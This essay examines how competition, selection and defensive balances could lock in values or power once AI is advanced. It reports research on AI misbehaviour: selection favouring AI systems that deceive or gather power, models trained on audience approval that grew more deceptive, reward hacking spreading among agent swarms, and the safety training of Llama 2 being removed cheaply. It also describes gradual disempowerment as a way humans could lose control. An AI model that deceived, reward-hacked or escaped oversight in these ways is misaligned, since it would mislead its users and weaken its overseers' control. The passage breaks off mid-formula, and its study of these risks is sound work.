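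Suppose each frontier colony can launch 1,000 ships and one in 100 survives to found a new colony. The frontier population would grow tenfold with each generation. Some colonists could leave earlier with fewer ships, or aim for more distant stars, without dying out, and their descendants would pull ahead. Others would have to do the same to keep up. Hanson showed that this continues until, on average, only one ship from each colony succeeds. A colony that spent anything on comfort or art would fall behind the frontier.

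Hanson did not present this as the only possible future. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he wrote that the mix of "personalities" among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, adds that colonists who made very long jumps would go through few generations, which leaves less time for selection. A group that started at 1 percent of the population and had a 1 percent advantage per generation would reach only 1.1 percent after ten generations. If it doubled relative to the others each generation, it would reach 91 percent.

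In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom described how the same process could remove what people value on Earth. He imagined human minds that run on computers and can buy standard modules for particular mental tasks. A mind that replaced its own arithmetic or planning with a better module would earn more. If minds kept doing this, the economy might end up full of efficient systems that feel nothing. He also considered a future in which minds stay conscious but only work, because play and humor no longer help anyone compete. He concluded that only a singleton could control evolution well enough to rule out such futures.

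The blogger Scott Alexander gave the argument its best-known form in the essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). *Notes From Moloch*, a collection of excerpts with commentary, quotes the essay's main principle, which is that when people compete for one thing, someone finds a way to get more of it by sacrificing something else. The others have to copy the sacrifice or lose, and eventually everyone is back in the same relative position without the thing they gave up. The commentary adds the example of local schools that moved the start of the year from late August to early August to give students more time to prepare for standardized tests. Once every school has done this, none has an advantage, and families have lost part of their summer.

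Alexander named four things that slow this process. People may have resources to spare, physical limits may prevent a sacrifice from bringing an advantage, competitors may have to please customers or voters, and people may coordinate. He expected technology to weaken the first three. Coordination could stop the process, but he warned that if one authority coordinates everything, "then you risk Stalin". He still hoped that a superintelligence with human values would take charge of the universe. Like Bostrom, he therefore preferred a world under a single authority, which rivalry is supposed to prevent.

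*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are completely selfish. It argues that niceness could win if people were only 95 percent selfish. A little generosity can solve many everyday problems, such as sharing a fishery. But over many generations, selection would also act on the remaining 5 percent. That generosity would survive only if generous groups did at least as well as selfish ones, or if somebody protected them.

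### Selection and imitation among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will meet the conditions for natural selection. Developers make many versions, base new ones on those that worked, and spread the most successful. Companies and armies under pressure will favor systems that do more work without supervision, and some of the most successful may be those that deceive people or gather power. He doubted that the forces behind human altruism would protect us. Animals often help relatives, or partners who can return the favor, but AI systems would not be our relatives and might need little from us.

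People still choose which AI systems to copy, much as breeders choose which dogs to breed. This choice helps if they can recognize the qualities they want. In 2025 Batu El and James Zou tested what happens when the choice depends on winning over an audience. They trained small language models on the sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. The audiences had not asked for lies, but they rewarded messages that contained them. In the sales task, sales rose 6.3 percent and deceptive marketing rose 14 percent. In the election task, vote share rose 4.9 percent and disinformation rose 22.3 percent.

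Bad behavior can also spread without selection. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. Vaid found that among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

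Selection can change a population's values without changing any agent's values, because some agents leave more successors than others. Imitation changes the agents themselves, so a single example may cause a shift that would otherwise take hundreds of generations. Imitation can follow the replicator equation too, if agents copy whoever does best. But Vaid reports that rejecting the teammate's cheat gave little protection, which suggests that the agents did not copy only what succeeded, and a habit that spreads this way doesn't have to help anyone compete.

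Imitation may be easier to reverse than selection, because the agents that picked up the habit still exist and their developers can retrain them. But the cheating in Vaid's experiments carried over to new tasks, so removing the original example might not stop it. An agent's behavior, including cheating, can also change without any change in its deeper goals.

### Losing control without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the worry from individual AI systems to whole institutions. Economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because they depended on them. Companies needed workers and customers, governments needed soldiers and taxpayers, and songs and beliefs spread only if people passed them on. If AI can fill all these roles, the institutions that rely on it most may outcompete the others, and their success will depend less on whether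 people benefit.

Each change could make the next one easier. Companies that grew rich by replacing workers could lobby for laws that favor automation. AI companions and AI-written stories could make people more comfortable with those laws, and a government that earned its revenue from automated companies would have little reason to repeal them. In the past, people could use one institution to correct another, as when voters made governments regulate employers. That becomes harder if people lose influence over all their institutions at about the same time. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become permanent without any AI system rebelling or any person seizing power.

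People with loyal AI advisers might see this coming and stop it within one country. But a country that restricted automation on its own could fall behind its rivals, so its government might see the danger and continue anyway. Whether countries can avoid the danger then depends on why they are competing and whether they would all prefer to stop.

### Two kinds of loss

In a talk in July 2025, Joe Carlsmith asked whether goodness can compete. He distinguished work from the values it serves. A parent can hire a much stronger guard to protect their child. In the same way, AI systems could outcompete people at every job and still work for human values, if people solved the technical problem of giving AI the goals they intend. Carlsmith thinks good values might be at a disadvantage even then, and that this is the clearest way to explain why gradual disempowerment remains worrying.

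Carlsmith distinguishes losses that everyone would like to avoid from real disadvantages of good values. An arms race causes losses that everyone would like to avoid, and a race to settle space could too. Suppose two civilizations compete for 100 galaxies, and traveling fast burns 40 percent of the resources in each galaxy they reach. If both travel slowly, each gets 50 galaxies intact. If both travel fast, each gets 50 galaxies but keeps only 30 galaxies' worth of resources. If only one travels fast, it reaches 90 galaxies and keeps 54 galaxies' worth, and the other gets 10. Each is tempted to go fast, but both would gain from an enforceable agreement to go slowly. In the ForeCast interview *Consciousness and Competition*, he says he is fairly optimistic about such cases, because nobody wants the waste and better technology should make it easier to bargain and to keep promises.

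Agreement is harder if one side doesn't regard burning resources as waste. If a civilization cared only about how many galaxies it reached, its competitor could still persuade it to cooperate by offering a few extra galaxies. Carlsmith's hardest case is a civilization that values growing and consuming resources as fast as possible for its own sake. It would gain nothing from slowing down, so its competitor would have to either burn resources it wanted to keep or be overtaken. Carlsmith calls such value systems "locusts", although he later regretted comparing them to a pest.

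### Copying a rival's strategy

The hope that good values can keep up depends on the *strategy-stealing assumption*, named after a method of proof in game theory. The method shows that in some games the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could use the same strategy. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, applied the idea to AI in 2019. Someone trying to fill the universe with happy people and an AI system trying to fill it with paperclips could both start by gathering resources. They would differ only in what they eventually made, so neither would have an advantage while competing.

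Christiano offered this as an approximation and discussed many possible exceptions. Growth for its own sake is the exception Carlsmith finds most worrying, but he lists several others:

| Source of the disadvantage | Example |
|---|---|
| Moral limits on tactics | One side refuses to lie, cheat or steal |
| Harm caused by the winning strategy | The most productive economy relies on workers who suffer |
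| Something fragile to protect | One side has to keep human bodies alive during a war |
| Concern about changing values | One side checks the goals of every new AI system, and the other doesn't |
| Unequal persuasive power | One set of values is easier to talk people into |
| Caution | One side stops to consider whether its plan is right |

Bad people can have any of these disadvantages too. A dictator who wants to live forever also has a fragile body to protect, and a fanatic may worry even more than a liberal about followers changing their minds. Carlsmith concedes that he gets to choose the competitor from all possible value systems, which makes it easy to find one with an advantage. That doesn't settle whether anyone would ever create it.

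He thinks there is at least some pressure in that direction. People and organizations want power and money to get other things, but those who come to value power for itself may gather more of it. A company that cares only about growth doesn't have to start out that way. Competitors that spend less on everything other than growth may gradually replace those that spend more.

### Patient competitors

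Carl Shulman gave the strongest reply in 2012. He imagined two neighboring civilizations, one that wants to create happy lives and another that wants only to expand. The first can expand at nearly full speed until it reaches the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then turn its resources to making people happy.

The ships would have to carry instructions for what to do at the end, but these would take up very little space compared with the equipment for traveling and building new ships. Shulman suggested that the extra load might slow them by one part in a trillion. After the expansionists had traveled 10 billion light-years, the ships carrying instructions would be only a hundredth of a light-year behind. The expansion of our universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race has an end, and a difference that small would not decide the outcome as it would in an endless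 universe. Digital records can also include spare copies and error correction, so the instructions would be far less likely to mutate than genes.

Shulman's civilization would also burn resources for speed whenever that increased the total it could eventually use. This makes more sense early on, when each new colony can found many others, than near the end. Hanson accepted that patient colonists could keep a large share of the resources, but noted that they would need a lot of foresight and self-control.

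If Shulman is right, competition and values would become *decoupled*, meaning that how well agents compete would no longer depend on what they ultimately want. Competition would then leave the mix of values roughly unchanged, which would protect any values, good or bad, that were already powerful when it began.

Decoupling requires agents to pass on their values without slowing their growth much. Copying a file exactly is easy, but it could be hard to design a much more intelligent successor and make sure that it still wants the same things. Suppose this checking reduces growth by 1 percent per period. Agents that don't care what their successors want would then have the same advantage as the faster group in the replicator example. Their indifference would spread, but no particular values would, because their descendants would want all sorts of things. Values might then keep changing for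 as long as competition lasted.

Selection preserves only values that help agents compete, so different values may win if circumstances change. In this respect it fixes values less firmly than a dictator, who could preserve an arbitrary doctrine even if it made the whole world poorer. But a dictator might have a change of heart, while no single agent could call off the competition.

### What competition has produced

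Competition also produced much of what people want to protect. Natural selection gave us love for our children, friendship and a sense of fairness. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held a tournament for submitted computer programs that repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with or exploit one another. The winner, tit for tat, cooperated on the first move and then copied its opponent's previous move.

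In Axelrod's game, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who both defect get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If *w* is the chance of another round, two copies of tit for tat expect 3/(1 − *w*) points each. A program that always defects gets 5 from tit for tat in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). When *w* is more than one half, tit for tat scores more against a copy of itself than the defector scores against tit for tat. Selfish competitors can therefore have good reason to cooperate if they expect to keep meeting.

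This result doesn't cover how to treat those who can't reward or punish anybody. Humans cooperate on an enormous scale and also keep billions of animals in factory farms. If people became economically useless and militarily harmless, cooperation among powerful AI systems might do as little for us as human cooperation does for those animals. Carlsmith points out that markets have a similar limit, because they serve people in proportion to what they can pay.

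He adds that something can be glad a process created it without wanting that process to continue. In the ForeCast interview, he imagines small fish that create bigger fish, which then eat them. A middle-sized fish might reason that making bigger fish has gone well so far, since it led to middle-sized fish, but it would still be unwise to make the next size up.

Carlsmith doubts some people's hope that the winners' intelligence would be enough for them to discover what is right, even if there are moral truths to discover. Competitors usually benefit from good mathematics. But if being wrong about some area of mathematics made a mind more powerful, strong enough selection would produce brilliant minds with that one blind spot. Being wrong about morality could likewise make a mind more powerful.

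He is less sure how bad a world of pure growth would be. Its inhabitants would need advanced science to build good spaceships, and they might have to be conscious to think well. They might also keep adapting to one another, which would produce more variety than a world full of paperclips. He compares such a world to nature, which some people admire and others consider full of suffering.

Hanson doesn't think people should try to stop their descendants from evolving. In essays since 2023, he has argued that fear of AI is largely an old fear that later generations will have different values. Many of our ancestors would have found our values repugnant, and if they had managed to preserve their own, we might still have slavery. He also warns that the world has merged into a few large cultures that face little competition, so harmful customs can accumulate with nothing to remove them.

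This is a good argument against a single world culture, but a weaker one for letting growth decide which values prevail. Campaigners, more than competition for growth, led Britain to give up its slave trade. People who care about moral progress therefore have reason to protect argument and experiment from the most intense competition, as well as from dictators.

### Limits on competition

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would require restraining competition a good deal, at least from value systems aimed only at growth. Governments might have to forbid anyone to create such systems, or limit how fast they could reproduce, arm or settle space. He finds these measures frightening and compares them to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him. The authority enforcing the limits could become tyrannical, or it could protect incompetent incumbents and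 stop people from trying anything new.

Carlsmith argues that we could permit most competition and restrict only the dangerous forms, as market economies already do when they let companies compete on price but not by violence. He is replying to some pessimists who think selection happens at so many levels of society that stopping it would take what he calls "fractal totalitarianism".

Several independent powers could agree on such limits, but they would have to apply them almost everywhere. If agents making up 99 percent of the world complied, the other 1 percent could be in the position of the faster group in the replicator example. The others might still have time to respond, because with a 1 percent advantage that group would take about 240 periods to reach a tenth of the total. Slow selection leaves most of the world's power in other hands for much longer than a coup, which can succeed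 overnight. But the others could respond only if they noticed the trend and could still agree to act.

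## Can a balance among many powers itself become permanent?

Strong defenses might restrain competition without a world authority, because a country that nobody can conquer doesn't have to copy its rivals to survive. The Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* lists a defensive advantage alongside world government and global coordination as a possible way to avoid a future decided by competition. Strong defenses would also make it harder for one power to absorb all the others, but if attack became hopeless, every regime, including tyrannies, could last indefinitely.

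For most of history the world has been somewhere in between, partly because weapons kept changing. The land walls of Constantinople kept attackers out for about a thousand years, until Ottoman cannon broke through them in 1453.

### Defenses that never weaken

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes how this back-and-forth could end. Civilization may reach technological maturity, the point where it has discovered every major technology. If defenders have a large advantage then, it will last, because nobody will invent a new weapon to overcome it. He calls this indefinite defense-dominance.

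Strong borders would fix how much each power has, but not how it is governed. A democracy could still vote out its leaders, and people could still learn from their neighbors or move, if their governments let them. But if a regime had closed off all those routes, the only remaining remedy against it would be gone.

If no power could take anything from another, the initial division of resources would also matter far more than it does now. Today a country that starts with little can sometimes gain more by force, and one that starts with a lot can lose it. Shares would then change only through trade and gifts, and powers that began with little would have little to trade.

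### Dividing up space

MacAskill thinks the settlement of space could make a balance among many powers permanent, if each star system is much easier to defend than to attack. Settlement could also start soon after AI begins to speed up technology, because the first probes might need relatively little energy. Accelerating a one-kilogram probe to 99 percent of the speed of light takes roughly 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules. In two and a half minutes, the Sun gives off enough energy for 100 billion such probes, about one for each star in the Milky Way on a low estimate. This calculation leaves out wasted energy and the fuel needed to slow down. Each probe could carry an AI system and tiny robots that would build factories, then radio telescopes to receive further instructions.

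Somebody would have to decide who gets which stars, or let the fastest take them. MacAskill considers a rule of "finders keepers", an auction and a planned allocation, which could produce very different worlds. In a November 2026 podcast from Forethought, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed why SpaceX could give the United States about 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. The United States also has about a quarter of world output and 4 percent of the world's people. If finders keepers divided space by launch capacity, an auction divided it by output, and a planned allocation gave each person an equal share, the United States would get about 99, 25 and 4 percent of space.

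Equal shares may not stay equal, either. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by Fin Moorhouse, describes how the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth in the 1990s. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little money, and a small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth.

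Early divisions can have lasting effects even when they are weakly defended. In 1494 Spain and Portugal drew a line through the Atlantic to divide the lands beyond Europe between them. Other countries ignored the line, and Spain and Portugal abandoned it in 1750, but Brazilians still speak Portuguese.

### Would defenders really win in space?

Carlsmith is surprised by how often people tell him they are confident that war in space would favor defenders. A reader of his talk replied that the chance that defenders would have the advantage is perhaps 80 percent, which still leaves a substantial risk of conquest.

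Distance helps the defender. In *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, Sandberg points out that a missile fired at Mars would take months to arrive, so its targets would have time to move away. But they couldn't move the planet, and whatever makes probes cheap also makes weapons cheap. The one-kilogram probe would carry as much energy as a 130-megaton bomb, more than twice the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. If someone launched it from ten light-years away, defenders would have at most about five weeks between seeing the launch and being hit.

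A weapon like that can destroy a settlement but not capture it. If every power could destroy the others but none could conquer them, borders might be as fixed as they would be under perfect defenses. But they would be fixed only because everyone feared retaliation, and the risk of disaster would last as long as the balance did.

The size of space could also keep the world divided. Finnveden and colleagues give an example of lock-in in which groups that settle space in different directions might never be able to coordinate again. Two settlements 1,000 light-years apart would wait 2,000 years for a reply to each message, so they couldn't respond together to a new danger. To have a common rule, such as a ban on creating beings that care only about growth, the groups would have to agree on it and build in a means of enforcing it before their ships left.

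### A fixed constitution for each bloc

A regime whose borders nobody can breach would be permanent only if it could also prevent change at home. MacAskill explains how a government could do this by training an AI system to understand a constitution, with the goal of enforcing it, and making sure that every military and police system obeyed that constitution. The government would store copies of the AI system in many places. As the working versions learned and changed, it would reactivate the original to check that their goals were still the same. A world government could do this, but so could a single country that was able to defend itself.

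Copying protects the enforcer well against accidents. If each of nine copies independently has a 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted between checks, the chance that a majority are corrupted at once is about one in 80 million. It is harder to be sure that the original has the right goals or that the constitution itself is right.

A clause in the original US Constitution shows what could go wrong. The framers barred any amendment that would let Congress ban the import of slaves before 1808. Congress passed a ban in 1807, and it took effect on January 1, 1808, the first day the clause allowed. If the clause had had no end date and an incorruptible enforcer, opponents of the slave trade could have won every election and still been unable to change the law.

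Values could also become fixed without a dictator or a constitution. MacAskill notes that moral progress may depend partly on new generations who don't inherit all their elders' views. If people can choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and perhaps of their own children, they may pass on whatever values are respectable at the time. Several blocs could do this separately, and each would consist of people and AI systems that sincerely approved of how they lived.

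### Treaties that AI enforces

Blocs could also make the balance between them permanent by agreement. MacAskill suggests that two countries could design all their military and police AI to uphold a treaty. Each would need to inspect the other's systems well enough to know how those systems would act, which nobody can yet do reliably.

Moorhouse argues that the United States and China might want such a treaty early, while neither knows who would win a race for dominance. Suppose each has 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, each has a 50 percent chance of ending up with 10,000 units and a 50 percent chance of ending up with 1. If each values resources by their logarithm, so that every doubling is worth the same, the gamble is worth

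½ ln 10,000 + ½ ln 1 = ln 100,

or as much as 100 units for certain. An even split would give each side 5,000, so both should greatly prefer it.

In this example, a country would accept an even split until its chance of winning passed about 92 percent. At 95 percent, it would want at least 6,310 units. If both countries thought they had a 95 percent chance, their combined demands would exceed the total and no deal would be possible. The bargain also depends on both sides disliking risk, because a government that valued every unit equally would consider the even split and the gamble about equally good.

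Once one side had clearly pulled ahead, it would have little reason to share. Moorhouse therefore thinks the best time for a deal is before people understand much about what they are dividing. He recognizes that this conflicts with the usual advice to delay permanent decisions until people have had time to think. A treaty could be limited to the next twenty years, but then each side might race to get stronger before the next negotiation.

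Enforcement is a further problem, since neither country answers to a higher authority. Moorhouse considers several solutions:

- **Growing in step.** Each side expands at an agreed rate and punishes small violations. This works only if each can see what the other has, no single violation can be decisive, and both care enough about the future.
- **Binding oneself.** Each side installs AI systems that would damage its own assets if it broke the treaty. The other side would have to check that these systems really work.
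- **A joint enforcer.** The two countries build an AI-controlled military strong enough to deter them both.

Moorhouse is unsure whether any of this would work but is more hopeful than not. If the joint enforcer did work, it might itself amount to a singleton. A comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a forum post about Moorhouse's paper, goes further and proposes that the United States and China jointly build one "consensus" superintelligence, which would end their rivalry.

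### Whether the rivals stay different

A permanent balance would preserve more variety if the powers started with different aims. Buterin uses the phrase "commonality of motive" to describe how many large companies that all want profit push in the same direction without conspiring. Governments that all want to stay in power could do the same, each independently deciding to watch its citizens more closely and make its AI systems loyal to itself.

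Governments can also conspire. In 1975 the intelligence services of Argentina, Chile, Uruguay, Paraguay and Bolivia set up Operation Condor to help one another hunt down opponents who had fled abroad. All five countries were dictatorships by the next year. Although they remained separate states, many exiles were no longer safe after crossing a border.

Economists have a simple model of when such arrangements hold. Suppose *N* powers share a benefit equally in every period as long as they cooperate. One that cheats gets the whole benefit once and nothing afterwards. If each values the next period *w* times as much as the present one, cooperation pays when

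*w* ≥ 1 − 1/*N*.

Two powers need a *w* of only 0.5 to sustain collusion, but ten need 0.9, so collusion is easier among a few powers. It is also easier if rulers expect to live for a very long time and so care more about the future. The inspections that would let two blocs trust a peace treaty would also let them trust a promise to return each other's dissidents.

Hanson worries that cultures are merging. In *Can Humanity Choose Its Future?*, he argues that the elites who set policy have merged the most, so governments adopt similar policies without a treaty or a world government. For example, almost every country bans the sale of kidneys, and only Iran has a legal market. Even one exception lets other countries see the effects of a different policy. Hanson expects the shared culture to decay and other cultures to replace it. But if its members had already built it into AI systems protected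 by secure borders, other cultures might not be able to replace it.

Some evidence points against convergence. *Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart* reports that the values people expressed in the World Values Survey diverged across countries between the 1980s and 2020. Hanson could reply that the survey covers the public, while his claim is about elites. Which group matters more would depend on who chose the values of each bloc's AI.

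### What division is worth if nothing changes hands

Even if the balance became permanent and no bloc could ever reform another, division would still make worldwide tyranny less likely. If any government has a 20 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, then under a single world government there is a 20 percent chance that everyone lives under tyranny. With five equally populous blocs whose fates are independent, that chance falls to about 0.03 percent. But the chance that at least one bloc becomes a tyranny rises to 67 percent, and on average a fifth of humanity lives under tyranny in either case. Whether division is an improvement depends on how much worse it is for everyone to live under permanent tyranny than for some people to.

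Division can also raise the average through *moral trade*, in which parties with different values each give up something they care about less. One bloc might want to leave living planets untouched, while another wants to create as many happy lives as possible. The second could promise never to build on living planets in return for some of the first bloc's lifeless planets, and both would be better off by their own standards.

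Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) tries to estimate how many people should hold power to get close to the best possible future. In its example, 1 person in 10,000 has the right values and would devote most of their resources to them. A group of ten powerholders then has a 0.1 percent chance of including such a person, while a group of 10,000 has a 63 percent chance. One such person could do a great deal of good if most of the others cared little about distant galaxies and gave them up for little in return.

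Larger groups can also fund things that everyone values slightly. Suppose each powerholder cares a thousand times more about a personal project than about a common good, such as preventing suffering in distant places. None of them would fund the common good on their own. But if more than 1,000 of them agreed to contribute one unit each, each would gain more than they gave up.

Adding people also raises the chance of including somebody who would destroy everything. One hypothetical method is to trigger vacuum decay, a collapse of the present state of space that would spread across any border at nearly the speed of light. The essay considers it fairly unlikely that one person could do such damage, since others would probably demand guarantees before letting anyone leave the solar system. On balance, it puts the best number of powerholders at roughly 10,000 to a million, but says that these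 figures depend heavily on guesses and that the true number is probably higher.

The powerholders here are individual people rather than states, so five blocs under five dictators would have only five powerholders, too few to get most of these benefits. The dictators might still gain something from having equals who could tell them they were wrong. The essay also assumes that powerholders differ as much as people chosen at random, but people who seize power together are usually much more alike.

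Carlsmith doubts that dividing power among others does much to protect one's own values. He imagines many agents dividing up the universe, each pursuing its own goals as hard as it can. If one makes paperclips, another staples and a third thumbtacks, the result is no better for people than a universe of paperclips. He has not found a convincing explanation of why someone with no power should benefit when such agents have to deal with one another, though he notes the common intuition that this produces something healthier than any of them would produce alone.

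His doubt applies most strongly to agents whose goals have nothing in common with our own. Most people dislike suffering and want their children to do well, so a person who lost all influence would probably still find much to value in what other people built. That person could expect far less from a balance among AI systems with unrelated goals, however many systems there were.

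## What could keep a world of many powers open to change?

A divided world stays open to change only while technology, ideas and people keep crossing its borders and no power pulls far ahead of the rest. Most proposals for keeping it that way would spread AI, and control over it, more widely. But wider access to AI also enables more people to do serious harm with it.

### Making companies share

In his December 2025 essay on the balance of power, Buterin argued that the largest organizations used to stop growing because they were inefficient and because others copied them. He thinks that automation is making size less of a handicap and that governments should therefore make copying easier.

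One method is to let workers take what they know to a competitor. In 1985 Michigan, apparently by accident, began to enforce non-compete agreements, which forbid employees to join a competitor. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found in 2009 that this made inventors there about 8 percent less likely to change jobs. California does not enforce such agreements, so AI researchers there can move between developers. The Federal Trade Commission issued a nationwide ban on them in 2024, but a court blocked it and the agency stopped defending it the next year.

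Governments can also make a company license its inventions. AT&T settled an antitrust case in 1956 by letting other American companies use its existing patents for free, including those on the transistor. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found in 2020 that this led to a lasting increase in innovation, but not in telecommunications, where AT&T could still shut competitors out of the market. If AI works the same way, forcing a leading company to publish its methods would do little for newcomers who couldn't get chips or reach customers.

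Buterin also proposed a tax modeled on the European Union's carbon border charge. A company would pay more if it kept more of its technology proprietary, and nothing if it shared the technology openly. No government has adopted this. If a company earns $5 billion more by keeping a model closed than by publishing it, it would pay a $1 billion tax and keep the model closed. A $6 billion tax would lead the company to publish, even if the model could help someone build a biological weapon. The tax would therefore need exemptions for dangerous technology, which would give companies a reason to call their products dangerous.

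### Connecting without permission

Buterin also favors what the writer Cory Doctorow calls *adversarial interoperability*, in which a newcomer makes its product work with an existing one whether or not the owner agrees. For example, in the early 1980s Compaq wrote its own version of the basic software in IBM's personal computer, without copying IBM's code, so programs for IBM's machine also ran on Compaq's. Many other companies followed, and IBM lost control of the market.

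AI agents could make this much easier, because an agent can use a website the way a person does. But in November 2025 Amazon sued the start-up Perplexity to stop its agent from shopping on Amazon for customers. Platforms have a selfish reason to object, but also a legitimate one, since an agent that holds someone's password can leak it or fall for a scam. American law also bans breaking many digital locks, even for harmless purposes.

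The European Union's Digital Markets Act instead requires large platforms to open some of their services to competitors. In January 2026, the European Commission began to specify how Google must give other AI assistants access to the Android features that its own Gemini uses. A month earlier, Italy's competition authority had ordered Meta to suspend terms that shut competing chatbots out of WhatsApp. Requiring platforms to give access is safer than letting anyone connect, but newcomers have to wait for a regulator to act.

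Buterin also draws on *Plurality* (2024), a book by the economist Glen Weyl, Taiwan's first digital minister Audrey Tang and others, which promotes cooperation among people who remain different. In 2015 Taiwan used the online tool Polis to consult the public about Uber. Participants voted on one another's short statements, the software grouped people who voted alike, and organizers looked for statements that all the groups supported. The government drew on the results when it wrote new rules, though it was not required to. Because this consultation took place inside one democracy, it is weak evidence that such tools would work between governments that threaten each other.

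### Clouds and chips

Many AI developers depend on cloud companies that compete with them. Google owns part of Anthropic, rents it chips and sells a competing model. In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff reported that such partnerships gave cloud companies some control over developers and access to confidential information. The partnerships also committed developers to spend much of the money they received on their partners' clouds.

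*Structural separation* would forbid one company to own both businesses. Congress tried this in 1906 by barring railroads from carrying most goods they produced, so that they could not favor their own coal. In 1909 the Supreme Court weakened the rule by letting railroads own shares in coal companies. A similar rule for AI would have to cover partial stakes like Google's, but those stakes also fund some of the competition. The US Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its share of Anthropic, then dropped the request in March 2025 because of possible unintended consequences. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether the Digital Markets Act should cover Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services.

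Smaller states have little power over these companies, so some are trying to get their own chips. Oxford researchers found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centers specialized for AI. India's government has gathered about 38,000 chips, roughly a fifth of what xAI had at its Memphis site in mid-2025, and rents them to researchers and start-ups for less than a dollar an hour. In February 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion fund to help poorer countries develop AI. At about $30,000 a chip, the whole fund would buy 100,000 chips, with nothing left for buildings or electricity.

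Judging by Anthropic's figures, a training run near the frontier costs something like $140 million, so states could pool their money to pay for one. But they would still need someone to sell them the chips. Since July 2025 the American government has promoted exports of complete packages of American chips, models and software, which give a country access to AI but make it more dependent on the United States.

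### One national project or several

A government could merge its leading AI developers to protect their secrets and stop them from racing one another. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The US government has instead bought from several companies. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Having several suppliers made it easier to drop Anthropic a few months later, so competition among developers can also strengthen the government's bargaining position.

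In a 2024 paper for Forethought, Rose Hadshar tentatively opposed merging Western AGI projects into one, mainly because it would concentrate power. The leaders of a single project would have far more power than the head of any one company has now, and no competitor could expose their mistakes. A merger would end the race among Western developers, but it might alarm China into racing harder. A single project might be easier to guard, but it would be a more tempting target.

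Security could still be a reason to merge developers into a single project. If five developers each have a 5 percent chance a year of having their best model stolen, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 23 percent. A single project would be safer from theft unless its own chance was higher than 23 percent. But theft by a rival state may pose less risk of lock-in than a takeover by the project's own leaders, because the theft could help the rival catch up.

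### How widely to spread AI

In March 2026 Buterin debated Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the chip company Extropic and writes as Beff Jezos, on a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026). Verdon speaks for effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. According to *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, he argues that broad, competitive progress is the best protection against a monopoly, and that slowing down to build safeguards could let less scrupulous groups pull ahead. Buterin wants to speed up defensive technology in particular. Coinlive reports that he thought reaching AGI in eight years would be safer than in four, but doubted that humanity could choose the slower path.

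The best open models have stayed within months of the best closed ones, which supports Verdon's argument. But running those models takes chips, and a few companies and countries control most of the supply. Faster progress also makes a lead of a few months more valuable.

In November 2026, Buterin argued with the blogger Scott Alexander about whether a trustworthy developer should try to get ahead. Alexander had criticized "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), the idea that employees who think their company is recklessly building dangerous AI should quit and warn the world. He wanted to keep available another plan, in which the companies most concerned about safety would build a lead, pause when AI became really dangerous, and use the time to make one system safe. They would release it just before less careful companies caught up.

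Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that anyone who is sure they are the good side can follow this plan, and that both sides in an ordinary conflict may have equally good reasons to feel sure. If several companies tried it, each could see the others as a threat and race harder, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). In a reply quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander said he would prefer a pause that everyone accepted, including governments, and failing that, a pause among the most careful companies, though he accepted that those companies might fail to agree.

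Critics of open release worry about what happens when everyone catches up, because nobody can recall a model's weights after people have downloaded them, and users can remove its safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. In December 2026, after American agencies and technology companies urged a rapid change to new encryption methods, Mowshowitz (2026) warned in *AI #197* that AI would gain other abilities nobody had planned for. He thought some might have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead. A lead would give defenders time, but a few months would not be enough to replace all the world's vulnerable encryption.

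Buterin answers that open models also give more people the tools to defend themselves. He wants to combine open models with cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he also favors splitting model weights, presumably among several holders so that none could run the model alone. Current policy mostly permits open release. The American government has encouraged it since July 2025, and the European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some requirements unless they are powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk.

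A simple model shows how the two dangers trade off. Suppose *N* groups control leading AI systems. A single group would have a chance *D* of using its system to dominate everyone permanently, and this chance falls to *D*/*N* when there are *N* groups. Each group also adds a small chance *p* of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is then about

*D*/*N* + *pN*,

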